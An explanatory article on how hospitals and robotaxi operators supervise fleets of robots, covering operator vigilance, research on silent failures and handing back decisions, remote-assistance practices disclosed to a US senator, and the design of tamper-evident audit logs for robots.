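At 40 per cent workload, the supervisor has more than half the shift free, and the hospital may expect them to spend it watching the other robots. People are bad at this kind of monitoring. George and colleagues summarise older research on drivers, which found that people who change from driving to monitoring have too little to do, so their attention drops and they react more slowly, an effect called loss of vigilance. Over-reliance makes it worse, because someone who trusts the automation has less reason to check it.

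Automation can also weaken a person's sense of agency, the feeling that they are starting and controlling an action. Studies from 2011 onwards found that this feeling tends to decline as automation increases, and that people who don't feel they caused something are less willing to accept moral responsibility for it. Much of this work dates from the 2010s, so the machines it studied are out of date, but human supervisors haven't changed.

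These effects make a reliable robot harder to supervise in one respect. If a robot makes a serious mistake once a month, its supervisor gets little practice at noticing mistakes and a lot of evidence that checking is a waste of time.

### Drivers who had to catch a silent failure

A silent failure, in which the automation makes a mistake without warning, is the hardest case for a supervisor. George and colleagues tested how 24 drivers, aged 23 to 36, dealt with such failures in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. Each run covered about 1.4 kilometres of two-lane country road at a fixed 50 km/h. The drivers controlled only the steering and had to overtake nine slower vehicles on a road with oncoming traffic.

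After one run without automation, each driver did four runs with haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation steered together, and four with traded control, in which they took turns. On every automated run, the car at some point steered towards a motorcycle, as if its sensors had missed it. The researchers had warned the drivers that the system might fail and that they would need to intervene.

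The drivers reacted much faster under shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also intervened more often, used less peak force, and stayed more seconds away from a collision with the motorcycle. A likely reason is that drivers who are already steering with the automation can feel the wheel start to turn the wrong way.

Some of the gap in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. Under traded control, reaction time ended when the driver took over the steering. Under shared control, it ended when the driver's force began to oppose the automation's, which might happen even if the driver was just holding the wheel steady and had not noticed the motorcycle. The extra time to collision is better evidence that shared control helped, although that difference was only 0.35 standard deviations.

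After each run, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 whether they had had sufficient control over the car. Slower reactions went with higher ratings, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. They considered whether drivers who felt in control had become complacent and so reacted late, but that doesn't fit the comparison between the two modes, since shared control had both the faster reactions and the higher ratings. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like being in control than a small, early one.

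If that is right, a supervisor who jerks a robot away from a wheelchair at the last moment may feel more in control than a colleague who slowed it ten metres earlier. A hospital therefore can't use how much control its supervisors report feeling to judge whether they can intervene in time.

The researchers had predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt, and they found evidence for one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt understood by the car. The car was following a recorded path, so it understood nothing about its driver. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to make people feel understood. This is useful for comfort, but it means a supervisor's feeling of working well with a robot is weak evidence that the robot is responding to them.

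Drivers felt responsible in both modes, apparently because the researchers had told them they were. The hospital can probably make its supervisor feel responsible too by writing it into the job description, but the supervisor will still need 1.3 seconds to stop a robot.

George and colleagues give several reasons for caution. People may take more risks in a simulator than on a road, and real drivers also have to manage their speed. The participants were mostly young academics, and many had little experience of automated cars. The study considered only the driver, leaving out designers, regulators and other road users, and it measured each complicated idea with a single question. Most of the behavioural measures didn't predict the ratings, possibly because there were too few participants. Above all, feeling in control doesn't prove that someone is in control. The version of traded control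 also lacked the warning sounds and takeover requests that a real car might have, and the higher ratings for shared control came from an exploratory analysis that future studies need to confirm.

The simulator differed from a hospital most in how often failures occurred. The drivers met eight in about 14 minutes and knew that failures were possible, while a hospital supervisor might wait weeks for one. Supervisors would therefore probably react more slowly than the drivers did.

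### Decisions that people should have taken back

Supervisors also have to notice when a robot is about to make a decision that a person should make. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested this with 72 people, who each worked with two simulated firefighting robots in burning office buildings. The simulation was a simple grid on a laptop, but the researchers developed the decisions with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade, which uses a real firefighting robot. One decision was whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim.

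The robots' software estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, from 0 to 6, with formulas based on a survey of 54 people. If the building was hotter than the safety limit and the victim was far from the source of the fire, the formula for sending in a firefighter came to:

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse

With 40 minutes left, the decision scores 4.47. One robot handed the person every decision that scored above 3.5, which would include this one, while the other handed over only those above 5.0 and would make this one itself. The researchers put the proper boundary at 4.2, where people in the survey began to feel uncomfortable about a machine deciding. A person supervising the second robot should therefore have taken this decision back, which they could do by pressing a button.

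People took back only 27 per cent of the decisions that the second robot should have left to them. Nearly half never noticed any difference between the two robots, although one gave them 71 per cent of the decisions and the other 19 per cent.

The team had already suggested classifying such responses with terms from signal detection theory in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024), a paper based on a focus group of five experts. A hit is a sensitive decision that the person takes back from the robot, a miss is one that they leave with it, and a false alarm is a routine decision that they take back unnecessarily. By these definitions, 73 per cent of the sensitive decisions that the second robot kept were misses.

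The experiment also gave each person a score for meaningful human control, based on five measures:

- how much control they felt they had;
- how well they followed the situation;
- how well they understood the robot;
- whether they intervened at the right times;
- how responsible they felt.

These overlap with the properties George and colleagues asked about, but three of the five test knowledge or behaviour rather than feelings. The overall score was the lowest of the five scores, so a strong sense of responsibility could not make up for a poor understanding of the robot. The average overall score was 51 per cent with the robot that handed over more decisions and 47 per cent with the other, a small but statistically significant difference. Poor understanding of the robot was the most common reason for a low score.

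How much control people felt they had, including time pressure and keeping an overview, was the weakest measure in 26 per cent of cases with the robot that handed over more decisions. With the robot that kept more decisions, the figure was 12 per cent. However, failure to intervene correctly was the weakest measure in 19 per cent of cases with the robot that kept more decisions, compared with 1 per cent with the other. A hospital that sets its robots to call the supervisor more often would face the same trade-off, and its supervisor would have eight robots instead of one.

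People took back slightly more decisions when the robot explained a decision by listing the possible consequences of each option than when it showed which factors had produced its estimate. This did not significantly raise the overall score for control.

Nearly all participants rescued most or all of the victims with either robot, so the missed decisions hardly showed in the results. A hospital that judged its supervisors by completed deliveries could overlook the same problem. The experiment is limited because its participants were mostly students and graduates under 35, and its boundary of 4.2 is based on people's comfort rather than an objective standard. Moving the boundary would change the 27 per cent figure but would not explain why so many people failed to notice that one robot was keeping four-fifths of the decisions.

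### When should a robot ask for help?

If supervisors can't be relied on to notice which decisions to take, the robot's software can ask them. It then has to allow for how long an answer will take. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, describe established rules for transferring control that weigh the quality of each side's decision against the delay and the cost of coordination. They discuss AI agents in general, but a simple version for the delivery robot could look like this:

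ask if (p_person − p_robot) × L > w + i

Here p is each side's chance of choosing correctly, L is the time lost through a wrong choice, w is the expected wait for the answer, and i is the penalty for interrupting the supervisor.

Suppose a bed leaves a narrow gap in a hospital corridor. The software estimates that it has a 90 per cent chance of judging the gap correctly and that the supervisor has a 99 per cent chance. A robot that gets stuck loses 20 minutes (1,200 seconds), so asking the supervisor saves an expected 0.09 × 1,200 = 108 seconds, before counting the delay. If the expected wait is 10 seconds, the supervisor needs 30 to answer, and the hospital counts the interruption as another 30, the total is 70 seconds and the robot should ask. If three robots are already waiting, the answer could take two minutes, which is more than the time saved, and the robot would do better to take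 another corridor.

This kind of calculation is suitable only when a mistake only causes a delay. The hospital shouldn't weigh an injury against a few seconds' delay, so if a wrong choice could hurt someone, the robot should stop first and then ask. The rule also depends on the software's estimate of its own chance of success. In a silent failure, that estimate is wrongly high, so the robot never asks.

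Mirsky and colleagues also warn that repeated requests for approval become a burden, so each message should help the supervisor answer quickly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a handover include the robot's current state, the hazard, the task, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond. For the blocked corridor, the supervisor's screen might show that robot 5 has stopped outside ward 3 with an urgent sample, the gap beside the bed measures 90 centimetres, and the robot can wait two minutes.

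The supervisor should also have to confirm that they have taken over. Otherwise, the robot may stand waiting for a command while the supervisor assumes it is still driving itself. Someone also has to decide in advance what the robot does if nobody answers within the two minutes. For example, it could back into the last parking bay it passed and call the ward.

### What robotaxi companies have disclosed

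Companies that run driverless cars and trucks already use remote desks of this kind. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about their remote staff: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which his office published the following month, compares their answers.

Most of the companies let remote staff give advice but not drive. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told the senator that its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. If nobody answers its request for help, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's staff do not watch particular cars. When a car sends a question, someone from a pool of staff answers it, usually within seconds, and then waits for the next request.

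Tesla's letter describes wider powers for its staff, who can nudge a car forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it directly at up to 10 miles an hour (4.5 m/s). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour (0.9 m/s), but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
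| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms on average, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Suggest or approve a path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Suggest a path, nudge the car or, as a last resort, drive it | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | 150 ms within the US, 250 ms from the Philippines |
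| Zoox | Give guidance | 333 ms at worst |

The senator's office is concerned about these delays and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This concern is serious for a company whose staff may steer, because a car moving at 4.5 m/s travels 1.35 metres in that time. It is less serious for a stationary car that needs advice about a road closure, because the person takes several seconds to understand the scene anyway. The office acknowledges that neither research nor any federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance unsafe.

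Only Waymo gave enough information to work out a staffing ratio. Its *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles, although some vehicles will be parked or charging at any given time. The letters from Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Tesla contain no comparable figures, and several of the companies treat such details as trade secrets.

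Whether 43 vehicles are more work to supervise than eight hospital robots depends on how much help each one needs. The 43 vehicles would keep a person busy 40 per cent of the time if each needed about six seconds of help every ten minutes, whereas each hospital robot needs 30 seconds. Waymo's staff also work as a pool, so a call has to wait only if everyone qualified to answer it is busy, while the hospital's single supervisor has no one to pass a call to.

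All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, but Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on how long its staff spend on each trip. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the company reports more than 400,000 trips a week, so staff can spend an average of at most about 106 seconds per trip. The time they spend stepping in may be much lower, because the total includes waiting for calls and jobs such as checking whether a car is clean.

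Motional said that about 90 per cent of its cars' requests for help in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent now. This suggests that the cars have become better at getting round obstacles, but Motional did not give totals, so the number of requests could have gone up or down.

Working hours vary between the companies. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility's staff work under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and Tesla's typically do 7.5 hours of active work. May Mobility's arrangement looks the most sensible given research on vigilance, but staff who answer calls may tire differently from staff who watch camera feeds. The letters describe policies for managing fatigue but include no measurements of how quickly people respond at the end of a shift.

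### Pavement robots and home humanoids

Robotaxi ratios are a poor guide to other services. A pavement delivery robot, much like the hospital robot, is slow and can usually stop safely, so one person could in principle handle several. But researchers found field operators quietly following street robots on foot, so the people at the remote desk may be only part of the staff. A ratio that leaves out the followers overstates how independent the robots are.

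An operator guiding the arms of a humanoid robot in a home may need to give it their full attention, so the robot does not have to queue for an operator. But there is less time to intervene because the robot works within reach of people. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 65 centimetres, about the width of a kitchen worktop, in the 1.3 seconds that a remote stop takes. Freezing may not be safe either if the robot is holding a hot pan. The person standing next to the robot is most able to intervene quickly, but may be a child or a visitor with no training.

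Anyone considering either service should ask how many robots each operator handles at the busiest time of day, how long operators take to respond, what they are allowed to do, and what the robot does if the connection drops while it is holding something.

### Does a human in the loop make the service safe?

A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in a machine's decisions or can change them. Such a person offers very little protection against sudden collisions, and the robotaxi companies don't rely on one to prevent them. Waymo told the senator that remote assistance isn't meant for avoiding collisions in real time, which is the job of the car's own system.

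A person can help more when a situation is confusing and the vehicle can wait. Remote staff can direct a car round an unusual road closure, or get it out of the way when it is blocking others, without travelling to it. A hospital would get the same benefits.

People also make mistakes, and the machine may act on them. According to the senator's office, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's letter cites a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. The company has not published how often its cars' checks on human advice succeed or fail.

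Waymo also reports 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles than human drivers had in the same areas. This is good evidence that the service as a whole is safer than ordinary driving on that measure. It can't show how much the remote staff contributed, because the crash rate depends on both the cars and the people who assist them. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how often staff step in, which the companies are withholding, and what would have happened if they hadn't. Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced in March 2026 that he would introduce legislation with reporting requirements and standards for delay and staff qualifications.

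Silent failures, the mistakes that a car or robot's own software doesn't detect, are the largest gap in this arrangement because nobody is watching for them if staff respond only to calls. Research on vigilance gives little reason to expect people to do well at watching continuously, and the people in the firefighting experiment missed most of the decisions they should have taken back, even with only one robot to supervise. The hospital is better off putting its effort into onboard protection and tests that look for undetected mistakes.

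The hospital can also measure how quickly its supervisor can intervene. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends testing takeovers under a realistic workload and with realistic connections. At a quiet hour, a technician could send one robot slowly off its route along an empty corridor, without triggering an alert, while the other seven work as usual. If the supervisor typically takes 25 seconds to notice and stop it, the hospital has to assume that a robot at full speed could go 25 metres in the wrong direction before anyone intervenes. It should therefore keep its robots at least that far from any stairs that their sensors might miss.

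## What must a robot's log record, and why believe it?

Unless its robots keep an audit log, the hospital can't measure how fast its supervisor intervenes or establish who was steering when a visitor got hurt. An audit log is a time-stamped record of commands, decisions, control modes and interventions, kept so that others can check what happened. For every movement, it should record what someone requested, what the software sent to the motors, the reason for any difference, and who had control. Cryptography can reveal later tampering if someone with no stake in the accident holds part of the evidence, but it can't ensure that entries were accurate when they were recorded.

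### A flight recorder for robots

Large aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent that continuously records sensor readings and the robot's internal status. They argued that investigators need this data to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that accountability depends on knowing this. They also thought robots unlikely to win public trust without such a recorder.

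The argument about accidents is strong, though Winfield (2017), in the blog post *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, overstates it by calling proper investigation "impossible" without a black box. Investigators can still interview witnesses, watch security footage and examine the robot, but none of these would reveal that software had altered a command, because the change takes milliseconds and leaves no mark. The claim about trust is closer to a guess, since people ride in lifts every day without asking what the lift records.

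Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft open standard, free for anyone to read and use. They call the recorder "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to put robots among people without one. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves.

The draft has three types of record. A single "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. A single "data data" record gives the number of entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. "Robot data" records fill the remaining space and describe what the robot sensed, did and decided. In one example, a small wheeled robot stores its wheel angles, eight infrared readings and a numbered decision to turn left, with the reason "obstacle detected".

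Naming a responsible person fits the tracing condition well, although a name doesn't show that the person understands the robot. The draft is much too permissive about the rest of the record. Apart from housekeeping fields such as the time, everything in a robot data record is optional, including the position each motor should reach and the position it actually reached. On a strict reading, a recorder that stored only the robot's clock time would comply. The draft suggests recording movements once every two seconds, in which time the delivery robot travels 2 metres and its controller issues 40 speed commands.

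The draft standard has a field for a typed or spoken command, such as "Halt", but none for who gave it or for the control mode. Manufacturers could record both in the spare fields, but they would probably do so in different ways, which a standard is meant to prevent.

The draft standard seems never to have been finalised. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield called it incomplete because it covers only the data and their format, and he promised further versions. His blog post *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI* (2025) mentions a talk on accident investigation, but neither it nor his earlier posts on the project announce a second draft. The RoboTIPS research project, which produced the 2022 draft, presented it to robotics experts and policy makers at a meeting with a British parliamentary group, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's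 *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*. The World Economic Forum (2022) published the project's hope that the recorder would become standard in robots of all makes. A related standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, was published in 2021, according to the University of the West of England's *Responsible robots*. The 2022 draft is a useful checklist for a hospital writing a contract today, with most of the optional fields changed to required.

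### Crash data and handover data

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) describes UN proposals for two kinds of recorder in automated vehicles. An event data recorder stores data from the seconds around a crash, including the vehicle's speed and braking. This data may show that a car braked late, but not whether a person or the software was supposed to brake. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, therefore requires a second recorder to track who was driving. It logs when the automation switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when the driver overrode it.

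A vehicle can keep months of handover records because control may change only a few times on a journey. Crash data take up much more space per second, so a recorder keeps only a short period.

The delivery robot needs both kinds of data, but a crash trigger suits it badly. A car crash causes a sharp deceleration that is easily detected by an accelerometer, whereas a robot that rolls over somebody's foot at 0.6 m/s may be jolted less than when it crosses the sill of a lift.

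### One entry from the hospital robot

Suppose the supervisor is steering robot 5 past a bed with the joystick pushed fully forward. The bed is 1.1 metres away, and the safety filter cuts the speed as it did in the earlier calculation. A good entry might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 585,025 |
| Time, robot's clock | 14:07:31.250 |
| Operator | S-17, remote supervisor |
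| Control mode | Teleoperation |
| Requested speed | 1.0 m/s |
| Executed speed (sent to the motors) | 0.6 m/s |
| Measured speed | 0.64 m/s |
| Reason for the change | Safety filter: obstacle too close |
| Obstacle distance | 1.1 m |
| Safety functions switched on | Stop zone, slowdown zone, filter |
| Software version | 4.2.1 |

Suppose the robot then bumps a visitor standing behind the bed. If the log held only the executed speed, the supervisor would appear to have chosen a careful 0.6 m/s, when in fact the supervisor requested full speed beside a bed and the filter reduced it. The hospital would not learn about a habit that could hurt someone if the filter failed.

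A log with only the requested speed would be unfair to the supervisor in a different way, because it would suggest an impact at 1.0 m/s. The robot had roughly 40 per cent of the kinetic energy it would have had at that speed. Such a log would also hide software faults. If the supervisor had requested 0.2 m/s and a bug had sent 0.6 m/s to the motors, the log would show only the slow, correct command, which would not explain the injury.

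Blended control makes the omission worse. In the earlier pillar example, a log of only the executed commands would show the robot driving straight at the pillar, but not that the supervisor and the planner had both tried to avoid it.

The table includes the measured speed because it can differ from the commanded speed, as with the small test car. *Silicon Language* (2026) compares the two speeds for a robot following a target over 290 metres at a coal-mine test site, and the gap between the curves shows the controller's lag. The logs had plenty of data about the robot, but the researchers couldn't work out from them how accurately it had followed the target because nobody had recorded the target's state.

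The line listing active safety functions matters most when the log shows no sign that one intervened. If the requested and executed speeds are both 1.0 m/s, the filter may have checked the command and allowed it, or it may have been off. In the accident with the visitor's foot, an entry that recorded only "teleoperation" would not have shown that the slowdown zone was disabled.

An investigator must be able to use the logged software version to find the settings in force at the time, including the size of each zone. Without those settings, the investigator can establish that the stop zone didn't trigger but not whether it should have.

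Commercial robots already store some of this. *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026), a set of records from a working mobile robot, includes the robot's operating mode, position, velocities, diagnostic messages and the reported reason whenever it got stuck. A logistics manager needs these records to explain a late delivery, but explaining an injury also requires a record of the operator's side of the exchange.

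### Who had control, and did they accept it?

A transfer of control is a sequence of events, and a log that compresses it into one line can blame the wrong party. Here is the sequence that put the supervisor in charge of robot 5:

| Time | Event | In control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 14:06:58.0 | Robot stops at the bed and sends a request for help | Robot, stationary |
| 14:06:58.4 | Request appears on the supervisor's screen | Robot, stationary |
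| 14:07:21.0 | Supervisor opens the camera view | Robot, stationary |
| 14:07:24.5 | Supervisor accepts control | Robot, stationary |
| 14:07:24.8 | Robot confirms and the joystick goes live | Supervisor |
| 14:07:50.0 | Supervisor offers control back | Supervisor |
| 14:07:50.3 | Robot's software accepts after checking its position | Robot |

A cruder system might record "control transferred to supervisor" at 14:06:58, when the robot sent the request. For the next 27 seconds, the log would show the supervisor in control, even though they couldn't have moved the robot and spent most of that time helping a different one. If the robot rolled backwards down a slight slope at 14:07:10, the supervisor could be blamed for it.

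Handing control back to the robot's software needs the same care. The software should reject the handover if it can no longer determine the robot's position, and the log should record the rejection. Otherwise, a supervisor who lets go of the joystick and turns to robot 2 may leave robot 5 with no one in control, while the last entry in robot 5's log still names the supervisor.

The log should also record shift changes, which are easier to forget because no robot is involved. If the day supervisor logs out at 3:00 and the evening supervisor accepts the fleet at 3:04, the eight robots have nobody to call for four minutes. Refused and unanswered requests belong in the log too, as does every change to a person's permissions.

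The times around the moment the supervisor pressed "accept" are more informative than the press itself. This supervisor had the camera view open for 3.5 seconds before accepting, which is long enough to glance at a parked bed. Someone who accepts 0.2 seconds after the request appears can't have looked. To tell these cases apart, the hospital has to log what happens at the desk as well as on the robot, including which picture was on the screen and how old it was.

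### What fits on a memory card?

A robot that logs 20 command records a second, at 100 bytes each, produces 57.6 MB of data in an eight-hour shift. One camera recording at 5 megabits a second produces 18 GB in the same shift, over 300 times as much.

| | One robot, eight hours | Eight robots, eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Command records | 57.6 MB | 461 MB |
| One camera each | 18 GB | 144 GB |

A hundred bytes an entry is enough only if the software writes the fields as compact numbers. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) describes a system that records changes in a robot's picture of its surroundings as readable text, using about 634 bytes an entry. At 20 entries a second, that would be 365 MB a shift, which is still small compared with the video. So there is no good technical reason to leave the requested speed or the operator out of the log.

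Engineers often handle images separately for this reason. *The Rosario Dataset v2* (2025), recorded on a weeding robot in the field, stores camera images in their own compressed format and the other sensor messages from each run in a single file.

Logs are usually kept in a buffer that overwrites the oldest entry with the newest once the card is full, as in the 2022 draft standard. A 32 GB card holds about 14 hours of video from one camera, so if a visitor is hurt on Monday and complains on Wednesday, the video will already have been overwritten. The same card would hold 185 days of command records if the robot ran around the clock. Storing both in one buffer would be a mistake, because the video would overwrite the small command records, which the hospital could easily have kept.

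With event-triggered saving, the robot keeps video in a short buffer and, when an event occurs, copies the half-minute before it and the half-minute after it to permanent storage. Each clip takes 37.5 MB, so twenty clips a shift take 750 MB, compared with 18 GB for recording the whole shift.

The method saves no clip of an event that doesn't trigger it. A protective stop is an obvious trigger, but a robot that fails to detect a foot doesn't stop, so the worst failures are the most likely to leave no clip. The method also misses causes more than half a minute before the trigger, such as a warning that the supervisor dismissed ten minutes earlier. People should therefore be able to trigger a save too. A nurse who sees a near miss could press a button on the robot, and the supervisor could trigger a save from the desk.

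Mitrevski and colleagues built a prototype recorder for their hospital transport robots from a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a memory card. Their design calls for a separate power supply, so that the recorder can keep working if the robot's own supply fails. The recorder can also save space by skipping readings that have hardly changed, but somebody has to decide which changes are insignificant before knowing what the accident will be. They planned for each robot to copy its data to a central server when it returned to the charging station after a mission. A robot that catches fire or is switched off on the way won't get back to copy its data. The delivery robot could send its command records over the network as it drives, at 2,000 bytes a second, and leave only the video for the charging station.

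### How to expose a changed entry

After an accident, the hospital, the manufacturer and the remote-desk contractor may each want the log to show something slightly different, and at least one of them can probably edit it.

In the draft standard, each record ends with a checksum, a short number computed from the record's contents. The checksum helps detect accidental damage, such as corruption from a failing memory card. It doesn't protect against deliberate edits, because the draft specifies a non-cryptographic function and anyone who changes the record can compute a matching checksum.

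A cryptographic hash is a better fingerprint. The common SHA-256 function turns any amount of data into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different record with the same result. A hash chain then links the entries by including each fingerprint in the calculation of the next:

fingerprint of entry n = hash (entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

If someone changes the requested speed in entry 585,025 from 1.0 to 0.6 m/s, so that the supervisor appears to have driven gently, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint. The forger can compute a new fingerprint, but entry 585,026 depends on the old one, so that entry no longer matches its fingerprint either. To hide the edit, the forger has to recompute the fingerprint of every later entry.

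Rebuilding the chain isn't hard, because it contains no secret. A computer that worked as fast as Li's software checks entries would rebuild a whole shift's log in under three minutes. Li therefore calls the log "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof" and warns that someone who can replace the whole log and every outside reference to it can produce a flawless new chain.

Digital signatures add a secret, the robot's private key, which is ideally locked inside a security chip. The robot uses this key to sign the latest fingerprint once a second. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only a holder of the private key can produce one. Adding a 32-byte fingerprint to every entry and a 64-byte signature every second increases the command log only from 58 to about 78 MB a shift.

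A signature shows which key signed the log, so its value depends on who could have used that key. A manufacturer that kept a copy can rewrite the log and sign it again. An attacker who takes over the robot can do the same unless the keys change. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces one remedy to Schneier and Kelsey in 1999. The system repeatedly derives a new key and discards the old one, so an attacker who breaks in at noon can't re-sign the morning's entries but can still forge later ones.

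Finally, the robot could send its latest fingerprint once a minute to an outside body, such as a regulator or an independent time-stamping service, which would keep a copy. A day's fingerprints take up 46 kilobytes and reveal practically nothing about patients, because nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to the log. If the hospital later produces a log that doesn't match these fingerprints, the outside body can show that somebody altered it.

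The choice of outsider matters more than the technology. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging AI agents that use software tools, argues that a cloud company's check on the integrity of its customers' logs is useful only while everyone trusts the company. The check therefore fails when the company is a party to the dispute. A robot manufacturer that hosts both the hospital's logs and their fingerprints would be in the same position after an accident. The paper proposes publishing fingerprints on a blockchain, which seems more than one hospital needs.

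| What happens to the log | Hash chain alone | Chain and signatures | Fingerprints also held by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an entry | Visible, unless they rebuild the later links | Visible, unless they have the key | Visible |
| Someone replaces the whole log | Not visible | Visible, unless they have the key | Visible |
| Someone cuts off the last ten minutes | Not visible | Not visible | Visible, except for the final minute |
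| A faulty sensor produces a false entry | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| The software never records an event | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |

The last column holds only if the fingerprint was copied off the robot before anyone tampered with the log. Cutting off the end of the log is the easiest forgery, and it removes the record of the accident. If someone deletes the last ten minutes, every link and signature in the remaining chain is still valid.

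Li tested the chain on 103 simulated recordings of a Unitree G1 humanoid, totalling 78,369 frames. The software detected all 412 corruptions that Li had introduced, and the log took up only 1.72 per cent more space than an unprotected one. Any working hash check should detect every corruption, so this result mainly suggests that the software has no obvious bugs. The prototype is too slow for the delivery robot, because it rechecks the entire chain before adding each entry. It took 52 seconds to write 500 entries one by one, and the robot produces that many in 25 seconds. Li suggests writing entries in batches or checking only from the last verified point, either of which should fix this.

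### False entries, missing entries and wrong clocks

If the robot drives into a glass door that its scanner misses, its log will contain a correctly chained and signed entry that shows no obstacle. The entry accurately records what the software received, even though that data was wrong about the corridor. Security for the robot's internal messages has the same limit. It protects a message in transit but doesn't establish that the message matches the physical world, as *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out. An independent source, such as a corridor camera or the lift's log, can help because it is unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

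Missing data can be hard to notice. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident in which a fault kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log, which left the investigators less sure of their conclusions. Recording can also slow down when a computer is busy, which is often when something is going wrong. For this reason, the software in *Mind and Motion Aligned* (2025), built to collect training data from simulated robots, checks the logging rate of every data stream at each step. The delivery robot could do the same. It should write 20 command records a second, so investigators could later spot a second with only six, even though no link in the chain is broken. This check would not reveal an event that the designers never thought to log.

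Logs can also show events in the wrong order if their clocks disagree. Suppose a supervisor presses stop half a second before a collision, but the desk's clock is 1.5 seconds ahead of the robot's. The robot's log puts the collision at 14:07:40.0, and the desk's log puts the button press at 14:07:41.0. The supervisor seems to have reacted a second too late, so an investigator might not ask why the robot didn't stop. The two computers should synchronise their clocks over the network and log the remaining difference, since synchronisation can fail unnoticed.

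The draft standard has a separate field for the robot's own time, in case it differs from the recorder's. Its examples show how easily times go wrong. A summary written on 20 April gives 1 May as the date of the newest entry. In another example, a "Run" command appears between entries for 08:40:38 and 08:40:40 but is timed at 08:40:27.1, the same time as the user's earlier "Halt" command. These are surely typing errors, but an investigator who found the second one in a real log would have to work out whether the user had stopped or started the robot. Entry numbers help because they preserve the order even when the times are wrong.

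### Logs that include reasons

An entry such as "safety filter: obstacle too close" gives the reason for one change to one command. Investigators often want to know more, such as why the robot chose a particular corridor or what would have made it wait.

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes TRACE, a framework in which the software records the reasons for its decisions as it makes them. The perception layer lists each detected object with the sensor readings behind it. The second layer records what the software inferred from these objects, such as that an aisle is blocked. The third stores the chosen action, the alternatives, and the conditions under which the software would have chosen differently. The final layer compares the intended movement with the actual one and writes the time-stamped record.

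In one of Temel's examples, a robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away. The log records the distance and an estimated collision risk of 0.70. It also records that the robot would have slowed down if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2. This is more useful than "obstacle detected", because a hospital that disagrees with the 2-metre threshold knows which number to change.

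Temel tested TRACE in a simulated warehouse of 50 by 30 metres, with a robot making ten decisions a second. The robot made 100 decisions in each of five situations, which ranged from an empty path to a forklift on a collision course. By design, the program introduced faults, such as making the camera unavailable 12 per cent of the time and truncating the written reason 2 per cent of the time.

| Measure | What it tests | Result |
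|---|---|---|
| Evidence traceability | Whether each factor in a decision leads back to a sensor reading | 98.6% |
| Temporal continuity | Whether the log has gaps | 99.0% |
| Decision reconstructability | Whether the log holds the action, the alternatives and the reason | 98.1% |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because Temel chose the fault rates and the results largely restate them. The last figure is also inconsistent with Temel's report that 23 of the 500 decisions were not fully reconstructable, which would make it 95.4 per cent. That is close to what one would expect, given that 2 per cent of reasons were truncated and the program ran out of time to work out the alternatives in another 2.5 per cent of cases. Temel didn't run the rival methods, so the comparison with them rests on estimates of what they could do. Temel acknowledges other limits, including that no investigator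 has tried to use the logs and that the test involved no real hardware.

The three measures also check only whether a reason is present, so a log with wrong reasons could score 100 per cent on all of them.

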